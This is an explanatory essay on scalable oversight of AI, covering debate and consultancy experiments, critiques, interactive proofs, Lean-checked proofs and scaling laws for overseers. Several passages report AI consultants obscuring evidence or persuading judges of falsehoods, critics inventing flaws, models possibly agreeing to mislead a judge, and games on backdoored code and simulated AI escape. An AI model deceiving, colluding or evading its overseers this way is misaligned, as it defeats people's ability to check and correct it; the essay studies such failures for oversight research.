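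In *consultancy*, one model argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge questions it and decides whether to accept. In most experiments, a coin flip decides whether the consultant defends the right answer, so a judge who always agrees is right half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person checking one AI's answer at work is in much the same position. But an AI at work chooses its own answer, a setup researchers call *open consultancy*. Because the AI is usually right, always agreeing works far better there. Debate can therefore be more accurate than ordinary consultancy but less accurate than accepting whatever the model says.

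### Conversations and critiques

The simplest alternative to debate is to let people question the model however they like. Non-experts did this in the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, which belongs in the novice, ad hoc cell of the table. One group answered 100 exam questions from many subjects, and another answered 100 questions about long stories with only five minutes for each. With an unreliable AI assistant, they scored about 10 points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it.

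The researchers excluded two participants for being too good. Working without help, one scored 84% on the exam questions, compared with 57% for the rest of the group, and the other scored 89% on the stories, compared with 49%. Those leads of 27 and 40 points are similar to the largest gain from the assistant, although each comes from only one person.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and found a less encouraging explanation for the gains. On the exam questions, people who ended with the right answer had taken 4.5 turns on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people asked the assistant nothing. People may have simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer to the rest.

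A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can outscore both the model and their own unaided work without checking any of the model's answers. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model gets 70% right whether or not the person knows the answer. The person then scores 79%, which is 9 points more than the model alone. If the model's accuracy improves to 98%, the same strategy adds only 0.6 points to the model's score.

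The reanalysis doesn't prove that people did this. Hard questions lead to longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern. The strategy also can't explain the gains on the stories, because nobody knew those answers beforehand, and conversation length had no clear relation to accuracy there.

A critique is a shorter form of debate, in which a model points out possible flaws in an answer and nobody replies. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two earlier studies of critiques. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found the same for AI-written code. Both studies examined the value of critiques rather than the evaluators' expertise. The critics sometimes invented problems, so people still had to check the critiques.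 Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote better critiques but produced work that was harder to criticise, so better models don't necessarily make oversight easier.

### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Michael and colleagues used human debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, to study how debate would work with very skilled debaters. The debaters could read a science fiction story about 28,000 characters long, but the judges saw only the arguments and some short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

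Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, even though the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate and consultancy worked equally well, perhaps because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

Judges' mistakes suggest that debate should get better as debaters become more skilful, and that consultancy should get worse as consultants do. In 46% of the debates judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilful consultant could do more often. Judges also caused some of their own mistakes. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds. Requiring another round after every change of mind might prevent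 some of these mistakes.

The judges represent novices using a protocol, but they were novices only about the story. Most were experienced debaters who knew the process well, and they took turns as judges and debaters. The closest equivalent to experts are people who had read the story. Their score is 100% because the researchers chose only questions that every such reader had answered correctly with unlimited time. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from near 50% to 84%, a large improvement but still well below that of people who could read the text.

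*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate between AIs helped both novice human judges and weaker AI judges answer questions about texts the judges couldn't see. Debate helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. Stronger consultants, which argue for one answer without an opponent, made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether the consultants were right or wrong.

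Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, then tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, with weaker models as judges in place of novices. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side to argue. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate helped when the judge couldn't see the source text, but gave mixed results when the judge could see everything.

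When the judge can't read the text, debate can help by supplying quotations from it. In 91% of the debates Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%, so almost any genuine quotation was useful. The debaters argued for opposite verdicts, so they searched the story for the best evidence on each side. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from finding evidence, as in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, where quotations helped raters without any debate.

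When judges can see all the evidence, debaters have to help them understand it. This is harder than quoting passages the judges can't see, and it's the help an overseer with too little knowledge needs. Reading out the right line of a medicine leaflet is enough for a clerk who isn't allowed to open it, but it won't help one who has read the whole leaflet and still can't tell whether the dose is dangerous.

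Tests that hide a text from the judge can still resemble real oversight, because nobody can read every file in a large software project, even with full access. The early results are good evidence that debate can help when a judge can't read everything, but weaker evidence that it can replace expertise.

### An experiment with 507 human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges who didn't know much about the subject. The researchers wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft, each offering a true statement and a false one. For example, judges had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable.

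Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question for three rounds, with no more than 100 words per turn. The judges were people recruited online, who weren't allowed to look anything up. They chose a statement and rated their confidence, read one debate, and then chose again. The 507 judges were divided among five versions of the experiment:

| What the judges did | Right before | Right after |
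|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, among 92 judges, was statistically significant (p = 0.028). The people who later discussed the debate had done the same thing up to that point, and they gained 11.0 and 3.8 points. The three gains average about 10 points, which is probably a better estimate of the effect than 16.

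The 80 people who questioned a consultant became more confident, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, but not more accurate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests a reason. In its experiments, when listeners were unsure to begin with, AI models persuaded them of falsehoods about as well as truths. Arguing for the truth also helped AI models less than it helped human persuaders. A judge who hears only one side may therefore have little indication that this side is wrong.

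Discussion also raised confidence more than accuracy. After talking to other people, judges were right 62.2% of the time, slightly less often than before. After talking to two AI models, they were right 57.1% of the time, which was more often than before, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

### What is 57.6% worth?

Random guessing gets about half of two-option questions right. After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges were right, a result that guessing would match or beat about 9% of the time. The judges had scored below 50% before the debate, so guessing at random the second time would have raised their score by almost 9 points on average.

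The judges' changes of mind are stronger evidence that debate helped. Of the 54 judges who were wrong at first, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right at first switched to the wrong one. Reading the debate tended to move judges towards the right answer, but more than two fifths of all the judges still ended up with the wrong one.

That is too low for overseeing a good model. By the r/s condition, an overseer who is 57.6% accurate needs an r/s ratio of 14 to improve on an AI that is 95% accurate, compared with 8.1 for an overseer who is 70% accurate. Asking a weaker model would also have been more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model than the debaters, got about 85% of these questions right without reading any debate. Debate is meant for situations where nobody can trust the model's own answer, but the judges were still far less accurate than a model that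 was trying to be accurate.

Judges' confidence helped identify the more accurate judgments. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of judges were that confident. An organisation could accept the confident verdicts and hold the rest.

Carro and colleagues didn't test any experts, so the study can't show whether novices with debate beat experts working ad hoc. It does contain a rough measure of knowledge, however. Before the experiment, judges answered a general question about the topic, such as whether anyone has built supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the numbers of right and wrong answers roughly equal. These are the results for the 92 judges who read a debate and answered the same question again:

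| Judges | Before the debate | After the debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the general topic | 20.0% | 44.4% | 24.4 points |
| Right about the general topic | 61.7% | 70.2% | 8.5 points |

Debate helped the less knowledgeable judges more, but even after debate they were less accurate than the more knowledgeable judges had been before it. On average, debate raised accuracy by about 16 points, while being right about the topic raised it by about 34.

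This comparison probably exaggerates the value of knowledge, because the researchers wrote the specific statements to agree with the general ones. Someone who knows that supersonic aircraft exist has a strong hint about whether the United States banned their flights. Some people may also have guessed the general question correctly. The pre-debate figures come from people who had no AI, so they don't show how well people would have done by questioning a model in their own way.

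Combining judges improved the results further. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate but never met. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With a simple majority vote, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. After the debate, weighting produced only two more right answers out of 72 than majority voting, which could be luck.

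Most of the benefit of voting is what we would expect if judges made independent errors. Three such judges, each right 57.6% of the time, would reach a correct majority 61.3% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about 115 such judges, and people who had all read the same debate would probably share too many errors to reach it, however many voted.

### Weaker models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many proposals use a weaker but more trusted AI model instead. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models and found no consistent benefit. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Voting among three or seven AI judges didn't reliably help either.

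The contrast with people is less clear than the paper's title suggests. Most of the larger models already had the right answers, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy and more room to reduce it. Many of the people had started with false beliefs, so the researchers instructed some models to hold false beliefs too. Two models then gained 7 and 10 points on average across judges with true and false beliefs, while others barely changed. But a model told to believe something false may not respond to arguments as a mistaken person would. In any case, an organisation can't assume that a debate format that helps people will also help an AI judge.

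Elasky and colleagues tested when debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one, using it to produce *reward labels*. Developers often train a model by rewarding its good answers, and a weaker model may have to decide which answers are good. In their protocol, one model proposed an answer and a critic chose whether to agree with it. The two models argued, and the weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, decided whether the answer was right. In a comparison condition, judges saw only the proposer's argument, as in open consultancy, so no model had to defend an answer it believed to be wrong.

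The researchers measured the judges' performance with macro-F1. This score combines how well a judge identifies right answers with how well it identifies wrong ones, so approving everything scores badly. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles:

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
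| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points. Where debate helped, it did so mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers.

In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when a critic was present. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had verified the answer itself 67% to 82% of the time. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%. It treated the critic's opinion as something to report rather than check,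 much as people adopt an AI's verdict instead of looking at the evidence.

There were only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The successful pairs were also the most capable ones. All the judges were weaker models with a protocol, and the study had no ad hoc judges or human experts. But checking a claim before accepting it is a process skill, and a protocol can require it, for example by making the judge test every objection and record the result before giving a verdict.

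Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough to label an answer without a full debate. On the programming problems, hearing from two independent proposers didn't provide the same benefit as hearing from a critic. These results don't show whether rebuttals would help during training, or whether either method works where answers are harder to check than code.

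### Letting the models settle the disagreement

A debater with an assigned answer has to defend it even after seeing that it's wrong. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried letting the models switch answers. Two models that have given different answers look for the *crux*, the premise or step they disagree on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or reach five turns. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

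The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at first. These are the averages over two pairs of models, three sets of questions and two weak judges:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better of the two models alone | 64.6% |

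Debate gave these judges no useful way to tell the two models' answers apart, since choosing between them by coin flip would have been right half the time. Disagreement resolution did much better, but almost all of its accuracy came from the models rather than the judge. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Following the better model would have been slightly more accurate, and the judge could have identified that model from its track record, because the same model in each pair was better on all three sets of questions.

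The method is a case of novices using a protocol, since the judge is much weaker than the models, but it hardly tests oversight because Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honestly looking for the right answer. A judge who always accepts the models' consensus can't catch a mistake they both make or an agreement to mislead. Stronger judges did about three points better with debate than with disagreement resolution, perhaps because they could follow the arguments well enough to benefit from seeing them contested.

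### When the judge already knows the model's answer

Most debate experiments give judges no reason to expect either side to be right. Recchia and colleagues object that real overseers usually know what the model answered and that the model is usually correct. These overseers may then look for evidence that confirms its answer, a habit called *confirmation bias*, before any protocol can help.

The main experiment gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. The experiment therefore compares novices working mostly in their own way with novices following a loose protocol.

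The people with guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so across more than 5,000 investigations, people were slightly less accurate than if they had accepted every answer. They became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them. Some said they trusted the AI because they had found nothing to contradict it. Medical or legal experience made no detectable difference, though each kind was relevant to only some of the questions.

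This experiment provides stronger evidence against simple research guidance than against debate. Domain experts judged that only 39% of the guiding questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Nobody argued against GPT-4's answer or for the alternative, so participants had to find the flaw themselves. In a debate, that is the opponent's job. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their protocols were simple and that stronger ones might resist the bias.

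An earlier experiment, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe in a longer version of the paper, gives some support to that idea. In it, 192 people each answered four questions with help from an AI chatbot. Half of them first read an AI-written argument for each answer. That half was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other half and 75% for the model alone. The arguments had no clear overall benefit, but they made people more accurate when the model was wrong.

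Carro and colleagues recorded judges changing their minds, which also shows that debate can correct mistaken beliefs. But those judges had weak opinions about unfamiliar subjects and weren't checking an answer from a model they trusted. Their willingness to change therefore doesn't show that an overseer would abandon such an answer.

Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing protocols with open consultancy. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues came close to such a test. Its routing rule and evidence display beat the model alone, but people judged only the cases where the model was least confident, and they did not see its verdict.

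Debate could hide the model's verdict in the same way. The clerk would read the case for and against a drug combination without learning which side the AI had originally taken. That would remove the most direct source of confirmation bias, although a clerk who knows that the AI approves nearly every combination could still guess its verdict.

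## Can checks be made simple enough that expertise no longer matters?

A debate ends with the clerk deciding whose argument is better, even if the clerk never learns which side the AI took. An *interactive proof*, an idea from theoretical computer science, replaces that decision with a series of checks. A powerful *prover* makes a claim, and a much weaker *verifier* asks for details and tests them. The verifier accepts the claim only if it passes enough tests that a false claim would probably have failed at least one. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover or follow its reasoning.

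Suppose an AI multiplies two tables of numbers, each with 100 rows and 100 columns. Redoing the work by the ordinary method takes a million multiplications. Each round of Freivalds' check takes 10,000, and the verifier needs only arithmetic. The verifier tosses a coin for each column of the second table, adds up the columns whose coins came up heads, and multiplies the first table by the resulting column. The result should equal the sum of the same columns in the AI's answer. If one column of the answer is wrong, a round catches the error whenever that column's coin comes up heads, which is half the time. Five rounds with fresh coin tosses miss a wrong answer at most about 3% of the time.

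### When the person makes mistakes

The verifier in the theory is a program that never slips. In September 2026 Zhang, Foster and Sedoc adapted the idea to people in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Their protocol works like this:

1. The AI makes a claim, which stays fixed during the review.
2. The person chooses a check, the AI supplies the details it requires, and the person carries it out.
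3. One failed check ends the review, and the person rejects the claim.
4. Each passed check adds evidence. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects it if the allowed number of rounds runs out first.

The guarantee against false claims depends on two rates. Let q be the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and c the chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check the person gets wrong, so its chance of passing one check is at most

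1 − c(1 − q)

If q is 0.3 and the person errs on one check in ten, the combined error rate is at most 0.37 per check, or 0.7% for five checks (0.37⁵). Adding the two error rates gives a slightly looser limit of 0.4 per check, or about 1% for five (0.4⁵).

True claims suffer more. If every check must pass, the person has to get all five right to be sure of accepting a true claim, and the chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The person could therefore reject up to 41% of true claims, even if the AI always supplies the right details. These are the limits for several versions of the review, including two that change the assumptions:

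| Review | False claims accepted, at most | True claims rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 37% | 10% |
| Three checks | 5% | 27% |
| Five checks | 0.7% | 41% |
| Five checks, and a second person repeats any that fail | 1.5% | 5% |
| Five checks by someone who errs on all of them or none | 10% | 10% |

The fourth row shows how much a small rule change can do, though it is not part of the published protocol. Adding a second person who errs independently would rescue most of the true claims and only double the risk of accepting a false one.

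The last row shows what happens when errors repeat. Suppose one clerk in ten misunderstands the instructions and passes everything. The average error rate is still 10%, but a false claim now gets through about 10% of the time, however many checks the clerk does. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc therefore require the error limit to hold at every check, whatever happened earlier, and an average from a trial can't establish this. The limit must also hold when an AI presents accurate details in a confusing layout to make mistakes more likely.

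### Where expertise comes back in

An overseer working alone must err on no more than about 2% of checks to reject no more than 10% of true claims over five checks. Most people could probably manage that when comparing two times on a timetable, but few could when judging a step in a mathematical argument. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020), which the paper summarises, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

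In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's model, the chance of doing a check correctly rises with effort and expertise and falls with the amount the person must keep in mind. In their worked example, five Freivalds checks limit false acceptance to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for multiplying the tables directly with the same total effort. But these figures depend on how difficult each task is assumed to be. If direct multiplication is half as demanding as assumed, its limit falls to 3.4% and it also accepts more true claims. Greater expertise can have the same effect, since someone who can reliably check the whole answer gains little from splitting it up. So if small checks help, they should help novices most. Nobody has yet tested the protocol with people.

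Checks can also be easy and still not work. The paper's main example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and checks requirements at random. If the schedule has 100 requirements and breaks one of them, each random check has a 1% chance of picking it. An organiser who errs on one check in ten would need more than 300 passed checks to cut the risk of accepting the flawed schedule to 5%. Going through the full list twice would take 200 checks and miss the conflict about 1% of the time, if the errors were independent. With either method, an organiser with that error rate would almost certainly reject a perfect schedule, so software should do the checking.

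The two examples differ in how many checks a single error affects. One wrong number in the multiplied table affects half of all possible checks, while one clash in the schedule affects a single comparison. Random checks are useful only when one error affects many of the possible checks, or when a false claim contains many errors.

The organiser may also follow a hunch and ask about a session that looks suspicious. The guarantee still holds if each round keeps a fixed chance of a random check, though each pass then provides less assurance. An expert following hunches will usually find problems sooner than a novice would, but the guarantee is the same for both.

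Questioning an AI gives no such guarantee. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc report simulations in which one model answered and another challenged it with no prescribed checks. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones from the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures count only answers that Sonnet never revised. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of academic questions, Haiku accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. A stronger pair did better on the harder set, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 74% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Without a check whose false-pass rate is known, the result again depends on how much the overseer knows.

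### Proofs that software can check

Mathematics comes closest to making the overseer's expertise unnecessary. In a *formal proof*, every line breaks down into steps so basic that a program can verify them one by one. Most AI companies use Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly report on AI and mathematics, says the aim is to "remove expertise and persuasion from the picture". Of the two rates, q is close to zero and c is close to one, because Lean doesn't skip steps or accept a gap because it looks plausible.

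On this narrow task, software has already found mistakes that experts missed. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages and had never been fully understood by anyone. Quanta Magazine reports that while doing this the company found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Writing formal proofs used to take experts a great deal of tedious work, but in September 2026 a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. By November, Anthropic could do it in 30 hours.

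In October 2026 this kind of checking was applied to a result with much wider consequences. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* concerns 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle with n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether any combination of values satisfies every condition. Trying them all takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999. It holds that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Better algorithms might lower c, but the exponent would always grow in proportion to n.

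OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2^(k·n log log n/√(log n)) time, where k is a constant. The exponent shrinks relative to n as n grows, so it eventually falls below cn for every c > 0.

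Lean checks whether a formal theorem follows from its definitions and the basic rules of logic. A clerk who can run the program can confirm this as well as a professor. But Lean can't check whether the theorem is the one people meant.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

The theorem that Lean verified differs slightly from the one in OpenAI's paper. According to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026), its exponent has (log log n)² where the paper's has log log n. Someone who only compared the formulas might conclude that the check had failed. An expert can see that the weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, because its exponent also becomes a vanishing fraction of n. Stefan Szeider checked the Lean statement the day after the announcement and concluded that it correctly states the intended result (*OpenAI's claimed refutation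 of ETH*).

The hypothesis to refute also came in two versions. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains that the original is false if, for each c above zero, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(cn) steps, even if different values of c need different algorithms. The *uniform* version is false only if a single algorithm works for every c. OpenAI's is a single algorithm, so it refutes both versions. Proving a formal statement that allowed a different algorithm for each c would have refuted only the original, and a clerk would have had no reason to ask which version was refuted.

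A mistake in a formal statement can be much cruder than this. Mathematicians long tried to prove that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. If someone formalised this with a definition that counts 1 as a prime, Lean would accept a correct proof of a weaker theorem than the one intended. Anyone who remembers what a prime is could spot the error, but only by reading the formal definition.

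Formalisations do go wrong. In May 2026 Meta published a paper claiming to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, and Quanta Magazine reports that the result was "riddled with errors" but doesn't specify what kind. Since Lean rejects invalid steps, mistakes in a completed formalisation usually lie in its definitions, its statements or the extra assumptions it adds. Experts who examined the later formalisations by Anthropic and Axiom were satisfied with them.

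Asking another AI to compare the formal and ordinary versions reintroduces the problem of shared errors. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper as stating that AI models, "not a mechanical check", compared its Lean proof with the printed one. The theorem as stated in Lean is proved either way, but if the model had misread a definition while writing the proof, a copy of it could easily misread it the same way.

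Formal proofs still save experts a lot of reading. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that, for an earlier release of AI-written mathematics, someone checking the translation has to read 12 statements instead of 249 pages. They must also understand the definitions behind those statements, so the saving isn't quite twentyfold, but an expert could now oversee far more results. This only works for results that have formal proofs, and about a third of the hundreds that OpenAI released on 6 October had them.

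### Does the result matter?

The refutation establishes how the running time grows as puzzles become infinitely large, but not how long a puzzle of any particular size takes. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper that the algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) looked for better versions of Anthropic's approach and estimated that none in the family it studied would help with general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never beat the methods that practical puzzle-solving software already uses.

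In theory the consequences are large. Hundreds or perhaps thousands of published results show that some problem is hard *if* the hypothesis holds. These results have lost their support, but the problems haven't necessarily become easier. For example, Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing such results on an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. The paper proves that this assumption is equivalent to ruling out algorithms that take 2^(n^0.99) steps, or the same with any other fixed power below 1 in place of 0.99. The October algorithms are much slower than that on large inputs, so they don't contradict the assumption.

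A manager who saw only Lean's verdict might reasonably have worried about the company's encryption or ordered new scheduling software. It took people who knew the field to work out that neither response was needed and to identify which published results need repair.

Checking a proof also doesn't produce understanding. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls working through every step of a difficult manuscript as a graduate student in 1985. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". OpenAI makes a similar distinction in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which calls its manuscripts a form of "raw research data". It asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, these experts are Impagliazzo and Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis, and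 Ryan Williams. Others posted simpler proofs within two days.

In Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), Fortnow predicted that once software could verify proofs, referees would spend less time checking them and more time deciding whether the results deserved publication. Deciding that requires at least as much expertise as checking a proof.

### Which kinds of oversight allow such checks?

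A simple check can replace expertise only if the claim is definitely true or false, the evidence is available, and someone can show how often a false claim would pass. Here is how some common claims measure up:

| The AI's claim | A simple check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This is the product of two tables | Freivalds' check | Whether these were the right tables to multiply |
| This schedule has no conflicts | Compare every entry with the records | Whether the records are right |
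| This theorem is true | Run the proof through Lean | Whether the statement is the intended one, and whether it matters |
| This program never crashes | Run it on random inputs | Rare inputs that the tests missed |
| These two medicines are safe together | Find the quoted passage in the leaflet | Whether the passage settles the question |
| You should change your treatment | None for the advice as a whole | Most of what matters |

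The medicine example is typical of everyday oversight. The clerk can easily confirm that a quotation is genuine, but an AI can often find a genuine passage that seems to support a wrong answer, so nobody knows how often a wrong answer would pass. Checking more quotations doesn't help much if the AI chooses them all.

A hospital could instead have its pharmacists write a complete list of the drug combinations it forbids. The clerk would then only have to check the AI's claim that a pair isn't on the list. A clerk can do this with very few mistakes, and software can do it with fewer. This moves the expertise from the individual case to the design of the check, so the hospital needs the pharmacists' knowledge once for each pair instead of once for each patient. But if they leave out a dangerous pair, the clerk will approve it every time.

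No such list exists for open-ended advice. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's guarantees exclude contested judgments, creative work and finding out what people prefer, because these have no agreed truth to test against. Parts of the advice may still be checkable. If an AI recommends a stronger painkiller, a clerk can confirm the dose and how often it made patients drowsy in trials. But the patient has to decide whether less pain is worth more drowsiness, and a pharmacist's extra knowledge doesn't settle that either.

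## Where do gains from better protocols stop as models improve?

Most of the advice people want from an AI can't be fully checked, so an overseer still has to judge it. As the model improves, it makes fewer errors for the overseer to correct and gives more right answers that the overseer could wrongly change. For a simple protocol, we can calculate when these wrong changes start to outnumber the corrections.

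In the hybrid confirmation tree, two people must disagree with the AI to overrule it. If errors are independent, people of accuracy h improve on an AI of accuracy a only while

a/(1 − a) < [h/(1 − h)]²

Gains from better protocols stop when the AI reaches 84.5% accuracy if the overseers are 70% accurate, and 98.8% if they are 90% accurate, so the limit depends on the overseers' skill.

An organisation could also make the protocol stricter by requiring three or four people to disagree with the AI before they overrule it. The exponent then becomes 3 or 4. These are the AI accuracies at which the gains end:

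| Each person's accuracy | Two must disagree | Three must disagree | Four must disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 77.1% | 83.5% |
| 70% | 84.5% | 92.7% | 96.7% |
| 80% | 94.1% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.98% |

The stricter rules work with better models, but with four people who are 60% accurate, they stop helping at a lower model accuracy than with two who are 70% accurate. The gains also become tiny, as four people who are 70% accurate would raise a model's accuracy from 95% to only 95.4%.

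These numbers are illustrative, and the limits on real tasks are probably lower. People tend to share errors, and the tree did worse than the AI alone on all six datasets its designers tried. Shared errors also limit how much adding people helps. If everyone has the same misconception about 2% of the questions the AI gets right, they will overrule it on all of them, however many people the rule requires. An AI that is more than about 98% accurate would then do better alone.

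### Rating overseers and models

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem without fixing anyone's accuracy in advance. It treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it. The researchers had language models play both roles against one another in four games, and used the win rates to give each model two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as the overseen model. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

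Engels and colleagues expect skill at any game to go through three stages as general ability rises. It stays flat while a player is too weak to play properly, then rises steadily, then goes flat again when extra ability no longer helps. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, so becoming cleverer gains them nothing. A simple counting game showed all three stages. For the four oversight games, the researchers fitted lines to the results and used them to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a model 400 points above it in general ability:

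| Game | Overseer's rating as ability rises | Overseen model's rating as ability rises | Overseer's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, an inspection of programs | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames, a simulated AI escape | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other three games partly because a judge who picked a side at random would succeed half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the others.

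The slopes, or how quickly each side's rating rises with general ability, may be more informative than the success rates. In this framework, the protocol determines both the slopes and the size of the overseer's advantage over an equally able opponent. Suppose both ratings rise one point for each point of general ability. A protocol that gives the overseer 200 extra points then helps exactly as much as making the overseer 200 points more able, and that benefit is gone once the model improves by another 200 points. A protocol's benefit lasts longer if the overseen model's rating stays flat as the model improves. This matters especially for human overseers, whose ability won't rise with each new release.

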